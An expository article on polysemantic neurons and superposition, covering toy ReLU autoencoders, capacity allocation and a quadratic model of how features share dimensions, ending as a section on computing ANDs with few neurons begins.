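# Necessary and Incidental Polysemanticity in Neural Networks

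## Why one neuron can respond to unrelated things

A neuron in an artificial neural network is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Polysemanticity is common. In *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity*, Chan reports knowing of no serious study of neurons in full-scale image or text models that failed to find it. Its cause is less clear. One explanation is that networks represent more things than they have neurons, so some neurons have to respond to more than one. Another is that much polysemanticity is an accident of how training began or proceeded, and can occur even when there are enough neurons for each thing to have its own.

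A neuron is one unit in a hidden layer, which sits between a network's input and output. It takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's outputs, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a nonlinear function. In most work on polysemanticity, that function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero: $\mathrm{ReLU}(z) = \max(0, z)$. The function's output is the neuron's activation. A neuron "responds to" cats if pictures of cats give it a high activation.

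### A neuron for cats and cars

The standard example comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier also known as GoogLeNet. *Feature Visualization* (2017) probed its neurons by starting from random noise and repeatedly adjusting the image to raise one neuron's activation. An extra term in the objective rewarded differences among several such images, to reveal different things the neuron responds to. For unit 55 of layer mixed4e, the images showed cats, foxes and car bodies. The article described this as "strange mixtures of ideas" and gave it no technical name.

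Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), in *Zoom In*, called neurons that respond to unrelated things polysemantic. They described one that responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to activate it contain recognizable whiskers and eyes, furry legs, and shiny car fronts, which is evidence against another explanation they considered, that the neuron detects some subtle visual quality cats and cars share. Black, Sharkey and colleagues (2022), in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens*, show an InceptionV1 neuron that responds to dog noses and metal poles. In a small language model, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Monosemanticity*, found one that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text.

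A neuron is polysemantic only if it responds to unrelated things. InceptionV1 has a neuron for dog heads facing either way, built from separate left-facing and right-facing detectors. That neuron covers several cases of one concept, so it does not count as polysemantic. In text, inputs that seem to show several concepts may share a word form, as *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) points out. A neuron that fires on "bank" in passages about rivers and about money may simply detect the word.

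Researchers noticed neurons with many meanings before they called them polysemantic. According to Chan, neuroscientists were already discussing such neurons in the 1960s, and Geoffrey Hinton was writing in the early 1980s about what might produce them in artificial networks. Neuroscientists call the phenomenon mixed selectivity. Black and colleagues credit *Feature Visualization* and a 2016 paper by Nguyen and co-authors as perhaps the first to identify these neurons explicitly in image classifiers. *Zoom In* then named them as an obstacle to understanding how a network works from its weights. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them represents 25 possible connections, and nobody can consider those connections individually.

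### Features and directions

The unrelated things that a mixed neuron responds to are called features. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as the presence of a curve or of French text, though nobody has a fully satisfactory definition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) weighed three candidates in *Toy Models of Superposition*. The first, any function of the input, is too loose because it admits arbitrary blends like cat-plus-car. The second, any property people understand, leaves out whatever a network might discover that people have not. Elhage and colleagues leaned towards the third, a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably devote a neuron, but admitted that it is slightly circular. Toy models avoid this difficulty because the experimenter generates the data, so each coordinate of the input is a feature by construction.

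The activations of a layer with $m$ neurons form a list of $m$ numbers, which is a point in an $m$-dimensional activation space. Each neuron is one axis of that space. Much interpretability research assumes that a network writes each feature along a direction in this space, and that the directions add up:

$$h = f_1 w_1 + f_2 w_2 + \dots + f_n w_n$$

Here $h$ is the vector of activations, $f_i$ is the strength of feature $i$ on the current input, and $w_i$ is its feature direction. The features may be complicated functions of the pixels or words, but the step from features to activations is linear. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, each column shows how one feature spreads over the neurons, and each row shows which features affect one neuron. A polysemantic neuron's row has sizable entries for several unrelated features, while a monosemantic neuron's row has only one sizable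 entry.

In some layers, there is no reason to expect rows with a single entry. One example is a word embedding, the list of numbers that represents a word at the input of a language model. If you multiply it by any invertible matrix and the next layer's weights by the inverse, the model computes exactly what it did before, but with different axes. A ReLU restricts this freedom because it acts on each neuron separately. A penalty on the sum of absolute activations also restricts it. The layer then has a privileged basis, meaning that its axes are special. Elhage and colleagues stress that a privileged basis encourages features to align with neurons but does not guarantee that they will.

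### Three pictures in the plane

A two-neuron layer is enough to show how that alignment can fail. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) illustrates three cases.

In the simplest, feature 1 lies along the first axis and feature 2 along the second. Each neuron carries one feature.

If we now turn both directions by 45 degrees, the first neuron's activation becomes $(f_1 - f_2)/\sqrt{2}$ and the second's becomes $(f_1 + f_2)/\sqrt{2}$, so each neuron responds to both features. The directions are still at right angles, and the layer has lost no information. Adding the two activations and dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ gives back $f_1$ exactly, whatever the value of $f_2$.

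The last case has five features in the same plane, with directions spaced like the corners of a regular pentagon. A plane has room for only two perpendicular directions, so overlap is unavoidable. If one feature is active at strength 1 and the others are off, a readout along each feature's own direction gives 1 for the active feature, about 0.31 for its two neighbours and about −0.81 for the two farther ones. The nonzero readings for inactive features are called interference. A ReLU removes the negative ones, and a bias of −0.31 removes the rest but lowers the active feature's reading to 0.69. If two non-neighbouring features are active, the same readout gives zero for both and a positive value for the absent feature between them. Packing features this way therefore helps only when they are sparse, meaning that each is active on few inputs and two are seldom active together.

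The pentagon is an example of superposition, which means representing more features than there are dimensions, along directions that overlap. Shi and colleagues also require that a single decoder be able to recover each feature to within a stated tolerance. Without this condition, any set of overlapping directions would qualify, even one from which no later layer could extract anything.

In the rotated picture the neurons are polysemantic, but there is no superposition. Rotating the axes changes the rows of $W$, which determine polysemanticity, but not the angles between its columns, which determine superposition. If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must carry more than one feature, but a polysemantic neuron doesn't prove that the layer has more features than neurons. Chan describes polysemanticity as an observation and superposition as one hypothesis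 about its cause. He lists several other causes, including rotation, but still thinks superposition probably accounts for a substantial fraction of the cases seen in practice. Superposition can also occur in a word embedding, where it makes little sense to ask about single neurons.

The two ideas developed together, which may be why people still confuse them. *Zoom In* introduced superposition through a car detector in InceptionV1. One layer has a clean neuron for cars, which detects wheels below and windows above. In the next layer, the car feature is spread across many neurons that mostly detect dogs. Olah and colleagues inferred that this saves neurons, since a later layer can separate cars from dogs as long as the two do not appear together. That is plausible, but rotated features would also be spread over several neurons. The stricter 2022 definition compares the number of features with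 the number of dimensions. Anthropic, the AI company where much of this work took place, later described superposition and composition as two ideas within the older notion of distributed representations.

### Necessary and incidental polysemanticity

The terms "necessary polysemanticity" and "incidental polysemanticity" come from Lecomte and colleagues' *What Causes Polysemanticity?* (2024) and their preliminary report, *Incidental polysemanticity*. Polysemanticity is necessary when the data contain more features than the network has neurons, which forces features to share. They call this the classic origin story. Their own contribution is incidental polysemanticity, which arises even though there are enough neurons for every feature. In their toy model, two features can by chance start out most strongly tied to the same neuron, and training can then strengthen the tie. They present the two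 accounts as compatible, and one network could contain both kinds of polysemanticity.

The preliminary report uses "necessary" in two senses. In one place, it ties the word to a shortage of neurons. In another, it defines incidental polysemanticity by contrast with what is "necessary in order to achieve low loss", where loss is the error that training is meant to reduce. People who interpret trained networks often end up using the word in an even weaker sense.

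If a layer represents more features than it has neurons, at least one neuron must respond to more than one feature, whatever the loss and however training went. This counting argument is what Elhage and colleagues mean when they call polysemanticity "inevitable". But it covers only the features the network represents, and the world may hold many more, since a network with too few dimensions can leave features out. Chan imagines an environment with 10 million features and a model 10,000 neurons wide that represents just ten of them.

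Elhage and colleagues trained a toy network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then reconstruct them. When the features were active on most inputs, the network gave the two most important features a dimension each and ignored the other three. When each feature was absent from 80 percent of inputs, the network represented four features as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and ignored the fifth. At 90 percent, it represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. The network had five features and two dimensions in every case, so the shortage of dimensions cannot by itself explain the sharing. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) derives the same three outcomes (a full dimension, a shared one or none) from how much each feature matters to the loss.

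Mixed neurons can give the lowest loss available at a given width, even without superposition, as a small calculation by Bricken and colleagues shows. Four equally common features, A to D, never occur together, and each predicts a different next word. The model has a single neuron, which is either on or off. If the neuron fires only for A, the model predicts the next word with certainty a quarter of the time and otherwise splits its probability evenly among three words, for an average loss of $\tfrac{3}{4}\ln 3 \approx 0.82$. If it fires for both A and B, the model always splits its probability between two words, and the loss falls to $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$. No decoder could tell A from B using the mixed neuron's output, so the layer does not hold two recoverable features in one dimension. The result also depends on the loss function. This example uses cross-entropy, as language model training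 does, but under squared error the neuron that fires only for A may do as well as the mixed one, or better.

Finding polysemantic neurons in a trained network is weak evidence that the network needed them. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) trained networks with 1,024 neurons to recover 512 sparse features from a compressed input, and varied the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The networks all reached the same loss. At low learning rates many neurons were polysemantic, while at the highest, 503 of the 512 features had exactly one neuron to themselves and another five had two. The extra polysemanticity at low learning rates was incidental, because the networks had enough neurons to avoid it and it did not lower the loss. Similarly, in Chan's small experiments, networks wide enough to reach zero loss still learned polysemantic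 solutions.

Bricken's neuron fits neither label well. Its mixing lowers the loss, so it is not incidental, but it does not come from representing more features than neurons. Anyone who asks whether polysemanticity in a real network is "necessary" needs to specify whether they mean that it lowers the loss or that it comes from representing more features than neurons.

### Why the cause matters

Which remedy might work depends on the cause of the sharing. If the network has too few neurons, the natural remedy is to add more, because the counting argument no longer applies once there are as many neurons as features. Accidental sharing takes far more neurons to remove. *Incidental polysemanticity* estimates that it continues until the number of neurons is roughly the square of the number of features, so 1,000 features would need about a million neurons instead of 1,000. Changing the training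 should take less compute. The paper suggests, but does not test, splitting a mixed neuron into two copies, halving their outgoing weights, adding a little noise and continuing to train, in the hope that each copy takes over one feature.

Another option is to leave the network unchanged and decompose its activations afterwards. For rotated features, a suitable rotation is enough. Superposition requires finding more directions than there are neurons. A sparse autoencoder is designed to do this, and is trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned set. Chan warns that methods borrowed from other fields often assume only a few underlying variables, and so solve only the easier problem. Neither kind of decomposition would help with Bricken's neuron, which has the same activation for A and B.

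## Sharing caused by too few dimensions for storage

Suppose two features must pass through a one-dimensional layer. Each feature is independently on (1) with probability $p$ and off (0) otherwise. A later step estimates both values from the layer's output. The loss is the expected squared error, summed over the two features.

One option is to store feature 1 and drop feature 2, always guessing that feature 2 is off. The guess is wrong with probability $p$, so the expected error is $p$. Another option is to store both features with opposite signs, $h = f_1 - f_2$, and read them back as $\mathrm{ReLU}(h)$ and $\mathrm{ReLU}(-h)$. If only feature 1 is on, $h = 1$ and the readings are 1 and 0. If only feature 2 is on, $h = -1$ and the readings are 0 and 1. If both are off, both readings are 0. The scheme fails only when both are on, because then $h = 0$ and both readings are 0 instead of 1.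 This happens with probability $p^2$ and produces an error of 1 on each feature, so the expected total error is $2p^2$.

At $p = 0.05$, dropping a feature gives a loss of 0.05 and sharing gives a loss of 0.005. Sharing has the lower loss whenever $p$ is below one half. Shi and colleagues, who work through this example, note that this slightly overstates the loss from dropping, since a better guess for the missing feature is its average value. With that guess, the loss from dropping falls to $p(1-p)$, or 0.0475 here, and sharing is better only when $p$ is below one third. They also show that the ReLU recovers about 95 percent of each feature's variance from the shared dimension at $p = 0.05$, while the best linear readout recovers half, however rare the features are.

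Dropping a feature causes error whenever that feature is active, while making two features share a dimension causes error only when both are active, which is much less common if the features are rare and independent. *Emergent Phases of Superposition* (Guo, Liu and Gore, 2026) uses this to show that a network with $m$ dimensions should always represent more than $m$ such features. If each feature is active with probability $p$ and $m$ features are already at right angles, adding another that points opposite to one of them gives a gain of order $p$ and adds error of order $p^2$.

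### The ReLU autoencoder

The standard model of this trade-off is the one with which Elhage and colleagues produced the pentagon. It squeezes a vector $x$ of $n$ features into $m$ dimensions and tries to rebuild it:

$$h = Wx, \qquad \hat{x} = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column $w_i$ of $W$ is the direction of feature $i$, and the model also uses these columns to read the features back. Each feature is zero with a fixed probability and otherwise uniform between 0 and 1. The loss is the squared reconstruction error, with the error on each feature $i$ weighted by an importance $I_i$, because some features help with a task more than others.

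Without the ReLU, the loss has a simple form (for Gaussian inputs and no bias):

$$L \sim \sum_i I_i\,(1 - \|w_i\|^2)^2 + \sum_{i \neq j} I_j\,(w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum falls as the network represents more features. The second is interference, which grows whenever two directions overlap. In this linear network, the interference always outweighs the benefit of an extra feature, so the best solution keeps the $m$ most important features and drops the rest.

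When only feature $i$ is active, with value 1, the ReLU changes the interference in the second sum to $\sum_{j \neq i} I_j\,\mathrm{ReLU}(w_i \cdot w_j + b_j)^2$. The term for feature $j$ is zero if $w_j$ points away from $w_i$. As in the pentagon, a slightly negative bias also removes interference from small positive overlaps. Interference can still occur on inputs with several active features, but sparsity makes these rare.

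Elhage and colleagues saw the same progression with 20 features in five dimensions as with five features in two. Each of the 20 features was 0.7 times as important as the one before. The less important features began sharing dimensions first, and the most important ones did so only at high sparsity.

To separate the effects of sparsity and importance, they went back to two features in one dimension. They fixed the importance of one feature at 1 and varied the other's from 0.1 to 10. They also varied how often each feature was active, from always to 1 percent of the time. At each setting they trained ten networks, discarded the one with the highest loss and averaged the rest. They compared the results with the exact losses of three candidate solutions: storing only the first feature, storing only the second, and storing both with opposite signs.

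These losses are easy to work out. Let $q$ be the probability that a feature is active and $I$ the importance of the second feature. A dropped feature, reconstructed as its average, costs its importance times its variance, which is $q/3 - q^2/4$. If both features are stored with opposite signs and both are active, each reading is off by the smaller of the two values. The mean square of that smaller value is $1/6$, so sharing costs $(1 + I)\,q^2/6$. Comparing the three gives

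$$\text{share if} \quad \frac{2q}{4 - 5q} < I < \frac{4 - 5q}{2q}$$

Below this range the model stores only the first feature, and above it only the second. At $q = 0.05$ the range runs from about 0.03 to 37.5, so two features can differ more than thirtyfold in importance and still share the dimension. The range narrows as the features become denser and disappears at $q = 4/7$. Above this density, the model always stores only the more important feature.

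The trained networks showed the same three outcomes, with sharp boundaries between them. Elhage and colleagues call this plot a phase diagram, a term from physics, because the best solution jumps from one arrangement to another as the settings change smoothly. Shi and colleagues report that Tom McGrath found a fourth outcome in an exact calculation for a version without biases. If both features are dense and important, the best single dimension can hold roughly their sum, which conflates the two.

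*From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) repeated the experiment with as many dimensions as features, and every feature got its own direction at all seven sparsity levels. With twice as many features as dimensions, 74 percent of features already shared directions when each was absent from 30 percent of inputs. This is good evidence that the shortage of dimensions causes features to share directions in this model. Individual neurons could still respond to several features, though, because the autoencoder's hidden layer has no privileged basis.

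### Capacity

Scherlis and colleagues treat the problem as one of dividing a limited resource. They measure how much of a dimension feature $i$ has to itself by its capacity:

$$C_i = \frac{(w_i \cdot w_i)^2}{\sum_j (w_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

The sum in the denominator includes $j = i$, so $C_i$ lies between 0 and 1. It equals 1 if $w_i$ is at right angles to every other feature direction. A feature with $w_i = 0$ has capacity 0 by convention. Elhage and colleagues call this measure feature dimensionality.

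If two features point in opposite directions, the denominator is $1 + 1$, so each has capacity $1/2$. In the pentagon, the readings for one active feature were 1, 0.31 twice and −0.81 twice. Their squares add up to 2.5, so each feature has capacity $1/2.5 = 2/5$. Like superposition, capacity does not depend on how the features line up with the neurons.

If the features are uncorrelated and have equal variance, the capacity $C_i$ is also the squared correlation between feature $i$ and its linear readout $w_i \cdot h$. A capacity of $2/5$ then means that the readout accounts for 40 percent of the feature's variance, before any ReLU reduces the interference.

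The capacities in a layer with $m$ dimensions cannot add up to more than $m$. Scherlis and colleagues prove this, and Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, give a shorter argument. Let $F = WW^\top = \sum_j w_j w_j^\top$, and suppose for simplicity that $F$ is invertible. The denominator of $C_i$ is then $w_i^\top F w_i$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

$$\|w_i\|^4 = \big(F^{1/2} w_i \cdot F^{-1/2} w_i\big)^2 \le (w_i^\top F w_i)(w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i)$$

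and dividing by $w_i^\top F w_i$ gives $C_i \le w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i$. Summing over all features,

$$\sum_i C_i \le \sum_i w_i^\top F^{-1} w_i = \mathrm{tr}(F^{-1} F) = m$$

In the pentagon, five capacities of $2/5$ add up to exactly 2, so those features use all the room there is.

### Who gets the capacity

Training can now be seen as dividing a limited budget of capacity among features. Let $L(C_1, \dots, C_n)$ be the lowest loss that a network can reach with given capacities. The task is to minimize $L$ subject to $0 \le C_i \le 1$ for every feature and $\sum_i C_i \le m$. Scherlis and colleagues assume that extra capacity never raises the loss and that every allocation within these limits can be realized by some embedding matrix. They prove the second assumption for their measure of capacity.

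Since extra capacity never hurts, an optimal network can use the whole budget. Call $-\partial L / \partial C_i$ the marginal value of capacity for feature $i$, meaning how fast the loss falls as that feature gets more room. At the optimum there is a single threshold $\mu$, the Lagrange multiplier for the budget, such that

$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} \;\begin{cases} \le \mu & \text{if } C_i = 0 \\ = \mu & \text{if } 0 < C_i < 1 \\ \ge \mu & \text{if } C_i = 1 \end{cases}$$

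If two features both had fractional capacity but different marginal values, moving a little capacity to the more valuable one would lower the loss. A feature gets no capacity if its marginal value is below $\mu$ even at zero capacity, and a full dimension if its marginal value is still above $\mu$ at a capacity of 1. This explains why many features in the toy models have capacities of exactly 0 or 1.

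Equal marginal values do not guarantee that sharing is optimal. When two equally important features each have half of one dimension, the effect of moving a little capacity from one to the other depends on the returns to capacity. Under diminishing returns, the transfer helps one feature less than it hurts the other, so the loss rises and the even split is best. Under increasing returns, the transfer lowers the loss, and each further transfer lowers it more, until one feature has the whole dimension and the other has none. More generally, if the loss is a sum of one term per feature and returns are increasing, no two features can both have fractional capacity at the optimum. A single feature cannot either, because the capacities add up to a whole number, so every feature gets a full dimension or nothing.

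Whether having too few dimensions leads to sharing therefore depends on the curvature of the loss. Scherlis and colleagues studied what determines the curvature by building a model whose loss they could solve by hand.

### The quadratic model

The target in this model is a weighted sum of squares, $y = \sum_i v_i x_i^2$, where $v_i$ is the importance of feature $i$. The network has $m$ hidden neurons, fewer than the number of features. Each neuron squares its input, and the network adds up the results:

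$$\tilde{y} = \|Wx\|^2 + b$$

The task is a small computation rather than pure storage, but dimensions are limited in the same way. The features are independent, with mean 0 and variance 1. Their kurtosis is $k = \mathbb{E}[x_i^4]$, which is 3 for a Gaussian and larger for a variable that is usually near zero and occasionally far from it.

Write $s_i = \|w_i\|^2$ for the squared length of a feature direction. The network's error is

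$$\tilde{y} - y = \sum_i (s_i - v_i)\,x_i^2 + 2\sum_{i<j} (w_i \cdot w_j)\,x_i x_j + b$$

The best bias cancels the average of the first sum, which replaces each $x_i^2$ by $x_i^2 - 1$. All the remaining terms then have mean zero and are uncorrelated with one another, so their variances simply add. The variance of $x_i^2$ is $k - 1$ and the variance of $x_i x_j$ is 1. Counting each pair in both orders, the expected squared error is

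$$L = (k-1)\sum_i (s_i - v_i)^2 + 2\sum_{i \neq j} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2$$

The first sum is the error from giving a square the wrong coefficient. The second comes from products such as $x_1 x_2$, which appear in the output but not in the target. Kurtosis multiplies only the first sum. It is high when features are usually near zero and occasionally large, so for such features, errors in the squares matter much more relative to the spurious products.

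By the definition of capacity, $\sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)^2 = s_i^2 (1/C_i - 1)$. The loss therefore splits into one term per feature:

$$L = \sum_i \Big[ (k-1)(s_i - v_i)^2 + 2 s_i^2 \Big(\frac{1}{C_i} - 1\Big) \Big]$$

For a fixed capacity, setting the derivative with respect to $s_i$ to zero gives the best length:

$$s_i = \frac{(k-1)\,v_i\,C_i}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}$$

A feature with little room gets a shorter direction, which limits its interference with others. The marginal value of capacity is then

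$$-\frac{\partial L}{\partial C_i} = \frac{2 s_i^2}{C_i^2} = 2\left(\frac{(k-1)\,v_i}{2 + (k-3)\,C_i}\right)^2$$

Capacity appears only in the denominator, multiplied by $k - 3$. If $k$ is above 3, the marginal value falls as $C_i$ grows, so features can share dimensions. If $k$ is below 3, the marginal value rises, and every feature gets a full dimension or none. If $k$ equals 3, the marginal value is constant, and equally important features can divide the capacity budget in any way without changing the loss.

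For $k > 3$, all features that share must have the same marginal value and hence the same ratio $s_i / C_i$. Calling that ratio $\lambda$ and solving for the capacity gives the optimal allocation:

$$C_i = \frac{k-1}{k-3}\,\frac{v_i}{\lambda} - \frac{2}{k-3}$$

Results below 0 become 0 and results above 1 become 1. The capacities must add up to $m$, which determines $\lambda$. A feature gets no capacity if $v_i \le 2\lambda/(k-1)$ and a full dimension if $v_i \ge \lambda$. Features between those limits share dimensions, and the range between the limits widens as kurtosis grows.

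Sparsity raises kurtosis. If a feature is active (nonzero) with probability $p$ and its active values have mean zero, its kurtosis equals the kurtosis of those values divided by $p$. Values spread evenly over an interval centred on zero have kurtosis 1.8, so such a feature exceeds the threshold when it is active on fewer than 60 percent of inputs. If the active values are Gaussian, any sparsity is enough. A feature that is never exactly zero can also have high kurtosis if it is sometimes far larger than usual.

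### Six features in three dimensions

For example, a network might have three dimensions for six features, each with importance 1 and a kurtosis of 10. This kurtosis corresponds to a feature that is active on 18 percent of inputs, with evenly spread values when active. Symmetry suggests that each feature gets capacity $3/6 = 1/2$, and the formulas give the same result. The best squared length is $4.5/5.5 \approx 0.82$, and each feature contributes about 1.64 to the loss, for a total of 9.8. If the network instead gave three features a dimension each and dropped the others, each dropped feature would add $k - 1 = 9$ to the loss, for a total of 27.

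Now let one feature have importance $V$ while the other five stay at 1. It earns a full dimension when $V$ reaches $\lambda$. At that point the other five share the two remaining dimensions, so each has capacity $2/5$, and

$$\lambda = \frac{s_i}{C_i} = \frac{9}{2 + 7 \times 0.4} = \frac{9}{4.8} = 1.875$$

The feature needs to be 1.875 times as important as the others to get a dimension to itself. Suppose instead that it gets nothing. The other five then share three dimensions, or $3/5$ each, so $\lambda = 9/6.2 \approx 1.45$. The feature is dropped when $V \le 2\lambda/9 = 10/31$, or about 0.32.

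| Importance of one feature | Its capacity | Capacity of each of the other five |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 0.5 | 0.14 | 0.57 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1.5 | 0.80 | 0.44 |
| 2 | 1 | 0.40 |

As the data become sparser and kurtosis grows without bound, the importance below which the feature is not stored falls towards zero, but the importance needed for a full dimension rises only to 2.5 times that of each of the other five features. In this model, a feature above that limit always has its own dimension, however sparse the data.

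With dense features the comparison reverses, and dropping features gives a lower loss than sharing dimensions. Evenly spread features that are active on every input have a kurtosis of 1.8. If all six have importance 1 and each gets capacity $1/2$, the total loss is about 3.4. Keeping three and dropping three adds 0.8 to the loss for each dropped feature, for a total of 2.4. There are still twice as many features as dimensions, but the best network drops half of them instead of making them share. At a kurtosis of exactly 3, both options have a loss of 6. If one feature then becomes slightly more important than the rest, it immediately gets a full dimension, and if it becomes slightly less important, it gets no capacity.

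Scherlis and colleagues checked the broad pattern by training both their own model and the autoencoder with quadratic, ReLU and GeLU (a smooth relative of ReLU) activation functions. The phase diagrams were broadly similar. Dense features switched abruptly between getting no dimension and getting a full one, while sparse features had a region where they shared dimensions. However, capacity rose smoothly with importance in their model, while in the autoencoder it stayed near $1/2$ over a wide range. With six features in three dimensions, the autoencoder's features sometimes shared dimensions even when one was orders of magnitude more important than the others, which cannot happen in the quadratic model.

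### How the shared features are arranged

The capacities do not determine the feature directions, but they restrict them tightly when they add up to exactly $m$. Scherlis and colleagues call such an embedding matrix efficient and prove that its features fall into separate blocks. Each block has its own subspace, orthogonal to all the others, so features interfere only within their block. Inside a block the directions are balanced, meaning that $\sum_i w_i w_i^\top$ is a multiple of the identity on the block's subspace.

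The proof of the capacity bound shows that the budget is fully used only if the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality is an equality for every feature. This requires every feature direction $w_i$ to be an eigenvector of $F$, so that $F w_i = \lambda_i w_i$. Eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are at right angles, so features that overlap must have the same eigenvalue, and they form a block. Within a block with eigenvalue $\lambda$, a feature's capacity is the squared length of $w_i$ divided by $\lambda$, and the capacities add up to the dimension of the block.

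In Elhage and colleagues' autoencoder, the blocks tend to be small, and with equal features they look like regular shapes. Each feature has capacity $1/2$ in an opposite pair, $2/3$ in a triangle, $3/4$ in a tetrahedron and $2/5$ in a pentagon. A triangle and an opposite pair hold five features in three dimensions, with capacities that add up to $3 \times 2/3 + 2 \times 1/2 = 3$. The quadratic model instead has one large block containing all the features that share dimensions.

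Six equal features can be stored in three dimensions as three opposite pairs, each along its own axis, or with one feature along each of the six long diagonals of an icosahedron, where every two directions have an inner product of $\pm 1/\sqrt{5}$. Each feature has capacity $1/2$ in both arrangements, so the quadratic loss is the same. The pairs do better in the ReLU autoencoder because their overlaps are all negative and only one other feature can interfere with each.

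Both arrangements have the same capacity budget, but the network is much easier to interpret if the pairs lie along the neuron axes, because each neuron then carries only two features. With the icosahedron, every neuron carries at least four of the six features under any rotation, since no three diagonals lie in one plane. The budget also doesn't determine how the blocks line up with the neurons, since rotating the hidden axes changes neither the quadratic loss nor the autoencoder's.

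Trained autoencoders use nearly all the available capacity. Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 of them, with 1,024 equally important features and between 16 and 512 dimensions, and found that the features' capacities always added up to nearly $m$, though the total fell slightly further short at high sparsity. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* found a larger gap in an extreme case. With 160 features in 20 dimensions, each absent from 99 percent of inputs, every feature had a capacity of about 0.08, for a total of only about 13 of the 20 dimensions. The network had not dropped the features, since their directions were long and the reconstruction was good. A cutoff on capacity alone would have misclassified all 160 as missing.

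### Where the theory stops

The kurtosis threshold of 3 is specific to the quadratic loss and does not carry over to a model with a ReLU, as the two on-off features from the beginning of the section show. At $p = 0.3$, each feature has a kurtosis of about 1.8 once its mean is subtracted, well below 3. Yet with a ReLU, sharing gives a lower loss ($2p^2 = 0.18$) than dropping one feature (at least $p(1-p) = 0.21$). The broader connection between sparse features and diminishing returns does carry over.

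Even that connection is incomplete for large autoencoders. In the quadratic model with kurtosis above 3, equally important features all get the same capacity, however many there are. Guo and colleagues trained ReLU autoencoders on 10,000 equally important and equally common features, about 50 of which were active at a time. In narrow networks, these identical features split into two groups, one stored with directions of substantial length and the other left with almost none. The stored group was always larger than the number of dimensions, and it grew with width until it included every feature. This split looks like a case of increasing returns, in which a feature's first bit of capacity helps little and the next bit helps more, so storing the feature faintly is worse than storing it properly or dropping it.

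The width needed to store every feature grows roughly as $a \ln(n/a)$, where $a$ is the average number of active features and $n$ is the total. For 50 active features out of 10,000, this is about 265, up to a constant factor. Below that width, the interference from storing one more feature does more harm than leaving it out. Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition*, reach a similar figure by studying what is possible in principle. They prove that if the directions are evenly spread and nearly at right angles, a ReLU readout can almost always identify which on-off features are active, as long as the expected number of active ones is at most of order $m / \ln n$. If the readout must work for every combination of active features, the guarantee covers only order $\sqrt{m}$ of them. In these results, storage is limited mostly by how many features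 are active together, since the total number enters only through a logarithm.

Apart from some extensions, these calculations for trained or optimal networks assume that features occur independently. The opening example shows how much this assumption matters. Storing two on-off features with opposite signs gives a loss of twice the probability that both are on, which equals $2p^2$ only if they are independent. The loss is zero if they never occur together and rises to $2p$ if they always do, which is worse than dropping one feature. In that last case, it is better to give both features the same sign and a weight of $1/\sqrt{2}$. Each reading is then half the sum of the two features, which is exactly right whenever both are on or both are off.

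Elhage and colleagues found all of these tendencies in trained networks. Mutually exclusive features ended up in opposite directions. Features that occurred together ended up at right angles if there was room, side by side if there was not, and merged into a single direction when space was tightest. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained autoencoders to reconstruct which of 10,000 common words appeared in passages of Wikipedia. With 200 dimensions, the directions for words with related meanings clustered together, and with 1,000 dimensions the twelve months formed a circle. Overlap between words such as "December" and "Christmas" helped to reconstruct both. The capacity formula treats every such overlap as lost room, so it may overstate how much harm sharing does for text.

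The capacity theory also describes the best possible network, given the importance and kurtosis of every feature, but it does not show that gradient descent finds that network. Elhage and colleagues placed five features in two dimensions and made one of them rarer than the rest. Once it was about 2.5 times rarer, the arrangement with the lowest loss switched from a stretched pentagon to two opposite pairs, with the rare feature left out. Networks near the switch often ended in the worse arrangement because gradient descent had trouble moving from one to the other. To find the better one, the researchers had to train each network several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

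## Sharing caused by too few neurons for computation

The ReLU autoencoder stores features but computes nothing new from them. Its output has one ReLU per feature, so a model that stores five features in two dimensions still has five ReLUs to remove the interference between them. The hidden layer needs no ReLUs, and when Elhage and colleagues added them there, the network learned positive biases that kept the neurons in the range where a ReLU changes nothing.

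When a layer has to compute, too few neurons means too few nonlinear functions as well as too few dimensions. For example, the AND of two on-off features is 1 only if both are on, and no weighted sum of the two equals it, even with a constant added. Computing it requires a nonlinear function, which only the neurons in the layer can provide. Unlike the autoencoder's hidden layer, this layer has a privileged basis, so features that share its neurons make those neurons polysemantic.

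In an early example, Elhage and colleagues trained networks with fewer neurons than features to output the absolute value of every feature. The absolute value is $\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, which takes two neurons per feature if features don't share neurons. When the features were sparse, the networks learned to share. Shi and colleagues describe one method the networks learned, in which a neuron that serves one feature also raises an unrelated output, and a second neuron lowers that output again. If the result is negative, a final ReLU sets it to zero.

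### Twenty-one ANDs from seven neurons

*Toward A Mathematical Framework for Computation in Superposition* (Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni, 2024) studies how few neurons a layer needs to compute the AND of every pair of its inputs. It focuses on ANDs because networks plausibly build complex features, such as the presence of a car, from simpler on-off ones.

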